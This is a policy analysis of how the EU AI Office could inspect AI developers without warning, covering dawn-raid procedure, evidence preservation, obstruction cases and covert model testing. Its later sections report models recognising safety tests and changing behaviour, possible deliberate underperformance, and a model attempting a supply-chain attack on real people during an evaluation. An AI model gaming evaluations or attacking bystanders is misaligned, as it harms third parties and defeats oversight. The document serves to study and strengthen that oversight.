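Now suppose the regulator announces its visits a month ahead and the company uses the time to clean up, so the chance of finding the breach drops from 50% to 10%. The expected fine falls to €6 million. To bring it back to €30 million, the regulator would have to visit every year instead of once every five years. Even if an unannounced visit needs twice the staff of an announced one, it would take less staffing than the five announced visits needed to match it.

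A regulator with few inspectors should therefore protect the quality of each visit before adding more visits. But this advice depends on how much notice lowers the chance of finding a breach, which nobody has measured for AI. If notice made as little difference as it did in the Danish hospitals, unannounced audits would find almost no more breaches than announced ones.

The example also leaves out consequences that may deter a company more than a fine, such as a recall or the loss of customers' trust. Even when inspections are unannounced, €30 million is a weak deterrent for a company of this size. Legislators who want to rely mainly on fines would need a higher ceiling, more frequent inspections or both. For models with systemic risk in the EU, deterrence has to come from requests, evaluations and whistleblowers instead.

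### A rule for choosing

The choice should depend on how quickly the company could alter the evidence and how much it stands to lose from an honest result. Where the law leaves the regulator free to choose, a reasonable rule would be:

- Give no notice if the company could change the evidence within hours and has a serious reason to do so. This covers logs, access settings, deployed filters and any case where a credible insider reports a cover-up.
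- Give short notice, of one to three days, if inspectors need particular people or equipment and the company could not fake the evidence in that time. An inspector checking whether a developer ran a six-week safety test could do this, as long as the computing records are safe.
- Give full notice, of several weeks, if the evidence is out of the company's reach or the purpose is to have something explained. Engineers will give a better account of how they trained a model if they have had time to prepare it.

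A regulator that makes routine visits should also choose at random which companies get notice, and record what each visit finds. With so few frontier developers, learning much from these records would take years, but the FDA's first initiative in India shows how easily an agency can make many surprise visits and still not know whether surprise helped.

Many inspections will involve more than one kind of evidence. The regulator should first secure the records in an unannounced visit and then make an appointment for the interviews, because the logs may be gone once the company knows about the investigation.

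## Carrying out the visit: entry, digital evidence and refusal

The European Commission has made surprise visits in competition cases for decades, and Article 75a gives the AI Office much the same powers. The AI Office does not appear to have published a guide to its inspections, so the best indication of how they would work is the Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections* (2024), which covers competition cases. For example, the AI Office might receive complaints about unmarked synthetic images from a chatbot and decide to visit the Dublin office of the American company that runs it.

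### Before the visit

An inspection starts with a written decision that sets out its subject. Inspectors do not have to expand on the decision or justify it to the company, so its wording largely determines what they may look for. Arnold & Porter's *It’s a new dawn, it’s a new day* (2013) discusses the 2012 judgments *Nexans* and *Prysmian*, in which the EU's General Court annulled part of a decision to raid two cable makers. The Commission had good grounds to suspect a cartel in high-voltage underwater and underground cables, but its decision covered electric cables in general. A decision to check "compliance with the AI Act" would be open to the same challenge. A safer decision would name the chatbot, the duty to mark synthetic images and the dates in question.

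The AI Office also has to be careful about what it tells its inspectors. In 2011 Commission officials inspected the German railway company Deutsche Bahn over its electricity prices. The Commission had also told them about a separate complaint concerning freight terminals. They found documents about the terminals, and the Commission used them to order further inspections. The Court of Justice annulled those orders in 2015 because officials who had been told about the complaint had not found the documents by chance. If the AI Office suspects that the company is hiding cyberattack results for its model, it should therefore not tell the team it sends to Dublin to check image labels.

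The AI Office should probably apply for a judge's permission even where national law does not require it, because otherwise a company that refuses entry could gain hours while officials look for a judge. Under Article 75a, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the judge may ask why the AI Office suspects a breach, how serious the breach would be and what part the company played in it, so officials should have written answers ready.

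### The first hour

On arrival, the inspectors show proof of identity and a written authorisation that names them, and hand over a certified copy of the decision. An employee who signs for the copy confirms only that it arrived, not that the company agrees to the inspection. The company may call its lawyers, but the inspectors can enter and choose which offices to work in without waiting for them. The inspectors will accept only a short delay before examining records.

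From that moment the company must preserve its evidence and tell its staff to do the same. The inspectors can instruct staff to block individual accounts, disconnect running computers from the network, provide administrator access and switch on a "litigation hold", a setting that stops a system from deleting files. They can also ask for log files that show how staff carried out the instructions.

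Most of the people who control an AI developer's records may be on another continent. When inspectors arrive in Dublin at nine in the morning, it is one in the morning in San Francisco. Few people there are awake to delete anything, but there may also be nobody available to give the inspectors access, so they should ask for the engineer on call.

Automatic processes will keep running during the visit. Many logging systems delete old entries on a schedule, chat tools can make messages expire, and software agents may have permission to change code and files at any hour. The inspectors should therefore have the company suspend automatic deletion and revoke permission for both people and automated accounts to alter the relevant records. They should do this before asking about images, because their questions will reveal which records matter. As far as possible, they should avoid blocking the security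 team's accounts, because that could expose the chatbot's users to an attack.

### Searching and copying

Inspectors in competition cases may search cloud services, servers, laptops and phones, including an employee's own phone if the employee uses it for work and it is on the premises. They may use the company's search functions or their own forensic software, while company representatives watch without interfering.

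The condition that a private device must be on the premises matters more at a company where many people work from home. An engineer's phone may hold the most candid messages about a product, but it may be at the engineer's home on the day of the visit. Competition law lets the Commission search private homes with a judge's permission, whereas Article 75a mentions only the company's business premises, land and property. The inspectors would have to look for copies of the messages on the company's systems, and might find none if staff had used a private app.

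For the complaint about images, the inspectors would look at chat channels, fault-tracking software, and the history of changes to the chatbot's settings. They would also want the model registry, a catalogue of model versions that usually records when each went into use and often who approved it. The registry could show which version was running when a customer received an unmarked image. Training logs, which record how a model changed as it learned, would mostly fall outside the subject of this visit.

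The inspectors make a forensic duplicate of a device, which can include deleted files recovered by their software. The European Commission's *Inspections* page offers a sample of the data that a company receives, with a "hash value", a short code calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the code, so either side can later check that nobody has altered the copy.

A hash is especially useful for model weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and copying it over a connection of one gigabit a second would take about four and a half hours. The inspectors would then have to guard an extremely valuable file. It would usually make more sense for them to watch an engineer calculate the hash, then record it and leave the weights where they are. If the AI Office later tested a model, it could compare hashes to check whether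 the company had supplied the same version.

Logs are harder to handle because a chatbot with millions of users may produce more in a day than a small team can sort in a week. When inspectors in a competition case run out of time, they can put a copy of the data in a sealed envelope, take it to Brussels and invite the company to watch them open it and continue the search. They can also leave the envelope with the company and return on an announced date. Inspectors would probably normally finish this way at an AI developer.

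### Questions, seals and the closing record

Inspectors may ask any member of staff to explain facts or documents connected with the subject of the visit, and may record the answers. If they question an employee whom the company has not authorised to speak for it, the Commission gives the company a set period to correct or add to the employee's answers. The original answer stays on the record next to the correction. Staff and the company also have some protection against incriminating themselves.

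In Dublin the inspectors may find only lawyers and salespeople, who cannot explain how the chatbot marks its images. They can still tell the inspectors who does know, which systems the company uses and how long it keeps its logs. The AI Office can then arrange a video call with the engineers or send a precise written request.

If the visit lasts more than a day, the inspectors can seal rooms or cabinets overnight. They make a written record when they attach each seal and another when they remove it, and the company is responsible for keeping the seal intact. Sealing a room does not protect records in the cloud, which someone elsewhere can still open. The nearest digital equivalent is a copy that nobody can edit, or an account whose new password only the inspectors know.

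At the end, the company reviews the documents the inspectors have selected. It can object that a document is legally privileged, contains sensitive personal data or is unrelated to the subject of the decision. The company then signs the list of selected files and receives a copy of the files. The inspectors take away two identical encrypted copies and wipe their forensic equipment. The duty to preserve evidence continues after they leave.

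### Temu in Dublin

A company can obstruct inspectors without shutting them out, as allegedly happened during a recent inspection in Dublin. Between 2 and 5 December 2025, Commission officials inspected the Irish subsidiary of PDD Holdings, the Chinese group that owns the online shop Temu. According to Houthoff's *New step in FSR enforcement*, it was the second surprise inspection under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, an EU law against unfair state support from outside the bloc. When reporters asked a week later, the Commission would confirm only that it had inspected "a company active in the ecommerce sector", as The Irish Times' *EU regulators raid Temu’s Dublin facility over concerns of Chinese state subsidies* (2025) reported.

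On 31 July 2026 the Commission formally accused the company of failing to cooperate. According to the European Commission's *Commission sends Statement of Grounds to Temu over possible obstruction of inspection*, Temu did not meet officials' requests for specific books and records, or for information on how it organises and manages its EU business and which IT tools and systems it uses there. The Commission describes these requests as customary early in an inspection, and says the lack of answers kept it from reviewing sources that might have been relevant.

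Temu (2026) replied the next day that it had "cooperated fully and complied with all the requests", and denied receiving any subsidies that distort the EU market. The Commission has not published the requests or the replies, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Temu has the right to see the file and respond before the Commission decides on a fine of up to 1% of annual turnover. PDD's 2024 revenue was about 394 billion yuan, or roughly €50 billion, so the maximum fine would be around €500 million. The Commission does not appear to have announced a decision by early December 2026. The subsidy investigation continues separately.

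The question about IT systems would be even more important at an AI developer. An inspector who does not know that a company has a database of safety incidents will not ask to see it, and a manager could keep it hidden for the whole visit by giving a vague answer on the first morning. Inspectors should ask for the list of systems in writing, note the time of each request and reply, and compare the list with what former employees and job advertisements mention. Eight months passed between the Temu inspection and the accusation, and a dispute that long will depend heavily on what officials wrote down at the time.

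### What obstruction costs

Obstruction can be as crude as shredding paper or as subtle as forwarding an email. The Commission has fined companies for several kinds:

- In 2008 it fined the German energy company E.ON Energie €38 million over a broken seal. Inspectors had sealed a room of documents in Munich overnight and found in the morning that someone had disturbed the seal. E.ON blamed, among other things, a cleaning product. The EU courts upheld the fine.
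- In 2012 it fined the Czech energy company EPH and a related firm €2.5 million, a case that National Law Review connects with the Commission's later emphasis on electronic evidence. The inspectors had asked the company to block several email accounts. Someone restored access to one of them, and staff diverted incoming emails away from others.
- In 2024 it fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million because a senior employee deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor after learning of the inspection. The Commission had halved the fine because the company admitted what had happened and cooperated.

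The Czech case is closest to the risk AI Office inspectors should worry about, because administrators can restore access or redirect data from anywhere. In competition cases, negligence is enough for a fine. Under that standard, a developer that forgot to switch off automatic deletion could be fined even if nobody meant to destroy anything.

Obstruction can also increase the fine for the original offence. In 2007 the Commission raised Sony's fine in a videotape cartel by 30% because one employee refused to answer questions and another shredded documents during the inspection.

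These sums are small for companies of this size, and the AI Act has a similar weakness. Article 75a refers to the fines in Article 99(5), which the 2024 text capped at 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million, whichever was higher. Failing to mark synthetic images can bring a fine of up to 3%. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would therefore face at most €200 million for obstruction and €600 million for the breach. Managers who cared only about the fines might do better to delete a log if they thought it was the only proof of the breach.

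The daily penalties for keeping inspectors out would exceed €200 million after 73 days, but they would not restore a deleted file. The best protection against deletion is a second copy that the company does not control, or a preservation hold within the first hour. The AI Office can also reclaim the full cost of enforcement if a company does not comply, although this is unlikely to worry a frontier developer.

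### The search of X in Paris

The closest thing so far to a raid on a frontier developer was a police search of X, which belonged to the same group as xAI, the maker of Grok. The police were looking for evidence of crimes, not carrying out a regulator's audit of how the company controls risk.

In July 2025 the Paris public prosecutor asked the gendarmerie to investigate X on suspicion of tampering with the operation of a data-processing system and fraudulently extracting data (Parquet de Paris, 2025). On 19 July the prosecutors sent X a judicial request for its recommendation algorithm. X publicly refused two days later (Reuters report in ThePrint, *X says it won’t cooperate with ‘politically motivated’ French probe*).

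X said it had a legal right to refuse, and that the investigation distorted French law to serve a political agenda and restrict free speech. It also objected that the prosecutors wanted to give its data to two researchers openly hostile to X. One of them, Maziyar Panahi, said he had no part in the investigation and had been named by mistake. X said the request included real-time data, while the prosecutors said they had asked only for the algorithm and had offered a secure, confidential channel for it.

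More than six months later, on 3 February 2026, police searched X's French office. Parquet de Paris (2026) announced that the gendarmerie's cybercrime unit had taken part and that Europol, the EU's police agency, was present. By then the investigation also covered Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes produced by Grok. The prosecutors summoned Elon Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. They described their approach as constructive and said the aim was to make X comply with French law in France.

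X called the search "law enforcement theater". According to Cyber Daily's *Paris X office raided by French police, Musk summoned for questioning* (2026), the company complained that its French staff were not the focus of the investigation and that prosecutors had ignored treaty procedures for obtaining evidence from abroad. The treaty argument is reasonable for records in the United States, but French police do not need American help to search an office in Paris.

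According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters, the US Justice Department refused on 17 April to assist the French, arguing in a letter that they were using criminal law to regulate "a public square" in a way contrary to the First Amendment. An xAI official thanked the department and urged France to end a "baseless investigation", Brussels Signal (2026) reports. The Paris prosecutors said they knew of no such letter and stressed their independence, according to CP24's *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe* (2026).

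Musk did not attend the interview. On 6 May the prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. The prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp, xAI and its holding company under formal investigation, a step that comes before any decision on a trial (Parquet de Paris, 2026). If the suspects do not answer a summons, a warrant from the judges can also place them under formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). The suspected offences now also included unlawful collection of personal data and breach of the secrecy of correspondence.

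In late August Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, this time in a forthcoming book (Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk*). There is no public report that the judges had granted the request by early December, and the prosecutors have not announced that they have obtained the algorithm.

The search probably surprised the people in the office that morning, but X had known for half a year that the prosecutors wanted its algorithm, so it had plenty of time to decide what the Paris office could access. A regulator that expects a refusal would do better to inspect first and ask afterwards. It should also choose outside experts who have not publicly criticised the company. X might have refused anyway, but it would have had one less argument for doing so.

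### Nuctech and records held abroad

A developer in California could tell inspectors in Dublin that the files they want are on American servers. Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, made a similar argument in April 2024, during the first surprise inspection under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation. European Commission officials inspecting its Dutch and Polish subsidiaries asked for several employees' mailboxes. Nuctech replied that the emails were on its parent company's servers in China and refused access, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Court order highlights the European Commission’s extensive dawn raid powers* (2024). The Commission told Nuctech to preserve the mailboxes and repeated its demand for access after the visit.

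Nuctech asked the General Court to annul the inspection decision and the demands for data, and to suspend them in the meantime. It relied on Chinese laws on data security, personal information and state secrets, which JD Supra's *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation* lists. In August 2024 the court's president refused to suspend anything, for two main reasons:

- The Commission has to be able to request information from outside the EU, or companies could escape scrutiny by moving their data abroad.
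- Nuctech had made only "mere general assertions", in a passage quoted by DLA Piper (2024). It had not shown that its European subsidiaries could not reach the data or that Chinese law stopped them from handing it over.

The Court of Justice dismissed Nuctech's appeal in March 2025. Both that ruling and the one under appeal concerned whether to suspend the demands, and the General Court has yet to decide whether the demands were lawful. At a hearing in April 2026, Nuctech said EU officials had made it hand over data "under duress". Crofts (2026) reports in *EU court questions Nuctech’s ‘accessibility’ of Chinese information in FSR raid* that the judges asked whether the way the company had organised its IT system might undermine enforcement. There appears to have been no judgment since.

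On 15 May 2026 China's Ministry of Justice declared the EU investigation of Nuctech "improper extraterritorial jurisdiction" and forbade any organisation or individual to comply with it, according to Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China’s Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules*. Nuctech now risks punishment in China for complying and in the EU for refusing to comply.

The reasoning from August 2024 would help the AI Office if staff in Dublin can open the Californian files. Skadden's *EU Court Upholds Commission's Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies* (2024) predicts that it will matter for other EU laws, including the Digital Services Act, although British courts have taken a narrower view of UK investigators' powers abroad. A developer could argue that investigating foreign subsidies naturally requires foreign evidence, while investigating a European chatbot does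 not. This argument seems weak when the chatbot's engineers and most of their records are in California.

A developer would have a better case if its Dublin staff really could not open the files. Frontier developers have good security reasons to give very few people access to model weights, and the EU requires them to protect models with systemic risk. An inspector should ask when the company introduced the restriction and why. A rule that has applied to every office for two years is probably there for security. A court should be much more suspicious if the company removed only the Dublin office's access, a week after receiving a letter from the AI Office.

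American law would give the developer weaker grounds for refusal than Chinese law gave Nuctech. The United States has no general ban on handing business records to a foreign regulator, so the developer would struggle to withhold its own test logs on that basis. It might have stronger grounds for withholding users' conversations, because the Stored Communications Act restricts what some online services may disclose to foreign governments. The US government may also take the company's side whatever the statutes require, as the letter about X illustrates. The AI Office could still fine the European subsidiary, but it would have no practical way to get the files.

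### Was the visit properly done?

Anyone reviewing an inspection afterwards, whether a judge, a journalist or the AI Office itself, could work through these questions:

1. Did the decision name the AI system, the suspected breach and the period? A court may annul an inspection with too broad a subject.
2. Did the AI Office tell the national authority beforehand and obtain a judge's permission where national law requires it?
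3. Had anyone briefed the inspectors about a different suspicion?
4. Did the inspectors identify themselves and hand over the decision before they started searching?
5. How soon did they stop deletion, including automatic deletion and changes made from other countries? If this took until the afternoon, the missing records may matter more than the ones they found.
6. Did they write down each request, the time and the company's answer? Without these notes, an accusation of obstruction becomes one side's word against the other's.
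7. Did they list the systems they searched and the ones they could not reach, with the company's reason for each?
8. Do the hashes of the copied files still match?
9. Could the company consult its lawyers, watch the search and object to particular documents?
10. Did staff answer only questions connected with the subject, and did the company have a chance to correct the record?
11. Is there a minute for every seal, both when the inspectors attached it and when they removed it?
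12. Did the company receive the same set of files that the inspectors took away, and did the inspectors wipe their equipment?

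## Testing the model without warning

Records can show what a developer did and what its staff knew, but a regulator usually has to test a model to find out how it behaves. A surprise test can fail if the developer learns about it and changes the model, its filters or the version it supplies. It can also fail if the model detects the test and behaves differently, much as Volkswagen's software did in laboratory emissions tests.

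### What each level of access can reveal

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard argument for giving testers more access than a customer has. At the time, outside audits of leading models mostly relied on black-box access, in which the tester sends inputs and reads outputs. A tester can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so rare failures are easy to miss. The tester also cannot study the model separately from its filters. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw, which is the main reason to test without warning.

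White-box access lets testers examine the model's weights and internal activity. They can run much stronger automated attacks and look for the internal causes of bad behaviour. They can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether it has dangerous abilities that it does not normally show. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise in which testers can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights.

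Casper and colleagues also recommend "outside-the-box" access to code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Testers need this even when they have full access to the weights, because they usually cannot work out from the weights how the developer collected its data or which tests it skipped. Companies have resisted such demands. When Google lobbied on the draft AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

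By 2026 the debate had moved on to how much access auditors need to support each kind of conclusion. Brundage and colleagues treat black-box access with generous query limits as the minimum. They also want auditors to test versions without safeguards, because they cannot see the worst a model could do while its safeguards are in place. In a level 1 audit on their scale, auditors might spend three weeks testing a system through a programming interface and find no evidence that it can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. They would miss abilities that take skilled prompting to bring out, and anything the company deliberately concealed. A level 2 audit lasts months and can catch a company that reports only its best results, but the auditors must still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

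Very rough estimates put the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for levels 3 and 4. Only level 4 includes regular unannounced inspections, and it might become possible in late 2027 if large investments begin soon. Today's audits are therefore poor at detecting deception, which surprise inspections are meant to catch. Quiet tests can fill a small part of that gap fairly cheaply.

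| Access | What a tester could find | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product treats customers, and whether its safeguards resist ordinary attacks | Abilities behind the filters |
| Interface without safeguards | What the model can do if someone gets around the filters | Abilities that prompting does not bring out |
| Internal versions | Risks from models that only staff use, and changes between versions | Versions the company has not disclosed |
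| Weights | Dormant abilities, and some internal signs that the model recognises a test | How and why the developer trained it that way |
| Code and training records | Skipped tests, problems in the data, and training on test questions | How the finished model behaves in use |
| Hosting infrastructure | Which version customers actually receive, and with which filters | What that version can do |

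An audit should not spend its whole budget on testing the model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of models, of the technical systems around them, and of company governance. Model audits give the most direct evidence of dangerous abilities, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest, as people find new ways to attack models. They also don't show whether someone could steal the weights.

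### What the European Commission can demand

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model by a deadline. Article 2 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 sets out how deep that access can go. The European Commission must specify the tools and components it needs, and the access may cover:

- programming interfaces
- "internal access", which the regulation does not define but which presumably means the versions and tools that staff use
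- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the tester interacts with the model

The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer gives its employees, and it can ask for more, since the text says that access "is not limited to" those levels. The main limit is that the access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. If the Commission only wanted to know whether a model refuses to help with cyberattacks, the developer could reasonably object to handing over the model's weights. The objection would be much weaker if the Commission suspected that the model had a hidden ability.

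The developer must also make sure that no technical or other constraints "materially impede" an appropriate evaluation. This should rule out an interface that blocks the tester's account after ten dangerous questions, or one that allows only a few queries an hour. The Commission can set minimum requirements for performance, latency (how long each response takes) and throughput (how much work the system handles at once). These can greatly affect how long testing takes. If an agent takes ten minutes per task, 3,000 tasks would take about three weeks run one after another, but five hours run 100 at a time.

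Article 2(3) allows the Commission to make the developer switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Without logs, the developer cannot easily see the questions, guess what the Commission suspects or train its next model on the answers. Brundage and colleagues ask companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. The EU rule lets the Commission enforce something similar without relying on a promise.

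But access logs also help a developer notice a thief, so an order to switch off all logging on the servers that hold the weights could create a security gap. An order limited to the Commission's own sessions would be safer. The Commission would also have to keep a full record itself, or the company could later dispute a damaging result that nobody could reproduce. One solution might be to let the developer's security system write encrypted logs that only the Commission can open.

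The developer must provide access without undue delay, but it could alter the model before the deadline, so the Commission needs some evidence from before the request.

### Three ways to test quietly

The simplest approach is to buy access as an ordinary customer, which EU market surveillance authorities may do under a cover identity when they check AI systems. This is cheap. If conversations cost 10 cents each, 3,000 would cost $300, and the same number of long agent tasks at $20 each would cost $60,000, still a fraction of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a level 1 audit. The tester sees what customers see and can collect answers before the developer has any reason to change them.

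Testing without warning has the weaknesses of black-box access, plus some practical ones. The developer may update the model during the test or give different customers different versions. It may close the regulator's account if its misuse monitors flag thousands of dangerous questions. It may also store the questions, so the regulator should not use its best test material this way. The regulator also cannot use this method to test models that only the developer's staff can use.

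A regulator could instead set up standing access and use it at times the developer does not know in advance. The interface might bypass the filters and include internal versions of the model, which would allow much deeper testing than a customer's account. Article 2 does not specify how long access may last, so the Commission could plausibly demand six months of access in one decision and choose its own test days within that period. The developer would have to receive the decision first, but it would not know the test dates. A court might ask why a single evaluation needed six months, so the Commission would have to justify the length in its decision, for example by pointing to frequent updates of the model.

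Standing access is expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their top two levels would cost several million dollars a year, including continuous access, and someone also has to protect a permanent route into an unreleased model. The developer also knows which interface the regulator uses and could connect it to a better-behaved version of the model. Brundage and colleagues propose secure environments that stop the company from observing or influencing a test, but these would help only if they contained the right model.

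A regulator can deal with that problem by checking, without warning, that the model in use is the one it assessed. During a visit, an inspector could compare the hash of the weights on a live server with the hash from the assessment. Without a visit, a tester could put the same questions to the assessed copy and the public service and compare the answers statistically, since models rarely answer twice in the same words. This kind of check is probably the cheapest of the three for an authority that has already done a full assessment.

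A matching hash shows only that the earlier results still apply to the model, not that the model is safe. The hash also doesn't cover the filters or hidden instructions that a company gives its chatbot, and either can change the chatbot's behaviour without altering the weights. A mismatch may be innocent, because companies often update their products. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each certification should name the model version, safety settings and route to the customer it depends on, and define which changes require a new assessment. An inspector could use that list to tell a routine update from a breach.

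These approaches work best together. A regulator that suspected a developer of hiding a weakness could first collect the model's answers as a customer, then demand full access, and later check without warning that customers were still getting the model it had assessed. If it demanded access first, it would lose its only chance to see how the product behaved when the company was not expecting a test.

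### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or inferred, that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls it a key issue in model evaluations. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports signs from the institute's pre-deployment tests that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

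Anthropic measures evaluation awareness in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This criticism is fair because a regulator needs to know whether a clean result makes the model look better or worse than it is.

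*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, also found evaluation awareness in several Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored 60%. That score can be compared directly with Anthropic's 43% only if both organisations measured the same thing, and wondering whether a situation is a test is very different from acting on that suspicion.

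Evidence is mixed on how much a model's awareness of being tested matters. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from a task that tempts models to cheat. When the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34% without that line. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The author did the research in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough to take seriously.

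In OpenAI's own study of agents, by contrast, all six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how the models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in the two settings. Stating that the agent was being evaluated made no significant difference. Stating the evaluation's purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The gap between evaluations and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

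The two findings may be compatible. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour both announced a test and hinted that it was about conduct. Inferring what the examiner wants may affect a model's behaviour more than inferring that it is being tested. But the studies used different models and tasks, so this is only a plausible explanation.

### What this means for a test result

Each test result should come with an estimate of how often the model recognised the test and how its behaviour differed when it did. A regulator cannot assume that models always behave better in tests, since the models in OpenAI's study behaved worse, and it cannot correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

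Good behaviour in a test that the model probably recognised is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, but bad behaviour in such a test still counts as evidence. AISI learned this in July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software or suppliers they rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the task during a cyber evaluation.

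*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replicated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar results. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer that answers a damaging result with "it knew it was a test" should therefore have to show that the model behaves differently when it believes the stakes are real.

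Tests of dangerous abilities have a similar imbalance. A success proves the ability, whatever the model believed about the situation. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, the tester may have prompted it badly, or the model may have underperformed on purpose. White-box access can help separate these explanations, but tools for reading a model's internal activity are not yet mature enough to settle the question alone.

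Testers are also trying to make evaluations more like real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when acting as research assistants in a simulated frontier laboratory, and analysed how well the models could tell an evaluation from deployment. AISI has built a tool on top of the open-source program Petri to simulate realistic deployment settings for such tests.

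*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a different method, in which OpenAI replays real conversations, with identifying details removed, using a model it has not yet released. Outside testers do not normally have a developer's private conversations, but they can use public collections. OpenAI ran five of its models on about 100,000 conversations from one such collection, WildChat, and compared the results with its estimates for real traffic. It warns that older public conversations may miss current failures because people now use AI differently. A regulator that wants realistic tests may therefore need recent conversations from the company, which raises privacy problems.

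### How many trials a regulator needs

Small tests can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose a regulator wants to rule out that a chatbot gives dangerous help once in every 1,000 attempts or more often. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials would be 0.999^*n*. For 95% confidence, the regulator needs that chance to be no more than 5%:

0.999^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

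The regulator therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. A tester who ran only 100 would see no failures about 90% of the time if the true rate was 1 in 1,000. If one of the 3,000 trials failed, the regulator could no longer rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, although the failure would not prove that the rate was that high. To rule it out despite one failure, the regulator would need about 4,740 trials.

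Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how many dangerous requests users make. If they made a million a day, the model would fail 1,000 times a day.

Evaluation awareness increases the number of trials a regulator needs. If awareness of the test influenced the model's choices in 43% of trials, as it did for Mythos 5.2 in Anthropic's audit, and the regulator discarded those trials, it would need to run about 5,300 to keep 3,000. It would also need white-box access to know which ones to discard, and the remaining trials might not be typical of real use.

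The second calculation is for catching a company that behaves differently when it expects a test. Suppose the model fails 1% of the time in an announced test and 3% of the time when the regulator poses as a customer. The regulator wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large (this is called 80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. The standard formula for the number of trials in each group is:

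*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 765

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 765 trials in each group, the regulator would expect about 8 failures in the announced test and 23 in the unannounced one. Detecting smaller differences would require many more trials, such as about 7,750 per group for a rise from 1% to 1.5%.

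Both calculations assume that the trials are independent. Three thousand slight rewordings of one question are much closer to one repeated trial than to 3,000 independent ones, so the questions should cover many subjects and styles. A regulator that tests 20 honest companies at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm, so it should repeat the test after a suspicious result before accusing anyone.

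The quiet and announced tests should draw their questions at random from the same pool. The model then has about the same chance of recognising a test in both groups, so a difference in results probably comes from something the company changed, such as the version or the filters. To measure evaluation awareness instead, the regulator should keep the version and filters the same and vary how realistic the questions are. If it varied both at once, it could not tell which had caused the difference.

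The results will also be more convincing if the regulator writes down its questions, measures and pass mark before testing. Brundage and colleagues recommend this practice, known as pre-registration, because it stops testers from choosing a standard after seeing the answers. To keep a test unannounced, the regulator could give the plan to a trusted third party and publish it afterwards.

### Who can do the testing

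The AI Office's small team for this work, its AI safety unit, employs more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The EU's cybersecurity agency also provides support. If a thorough evaluation occupied five people for three months, 40 people who did nothing else could finish 32 in a year, about one for each company that received a request for information in August. Many of those companies have several models. The unit also has other duties, so it would finish far fewer evaluations than that.

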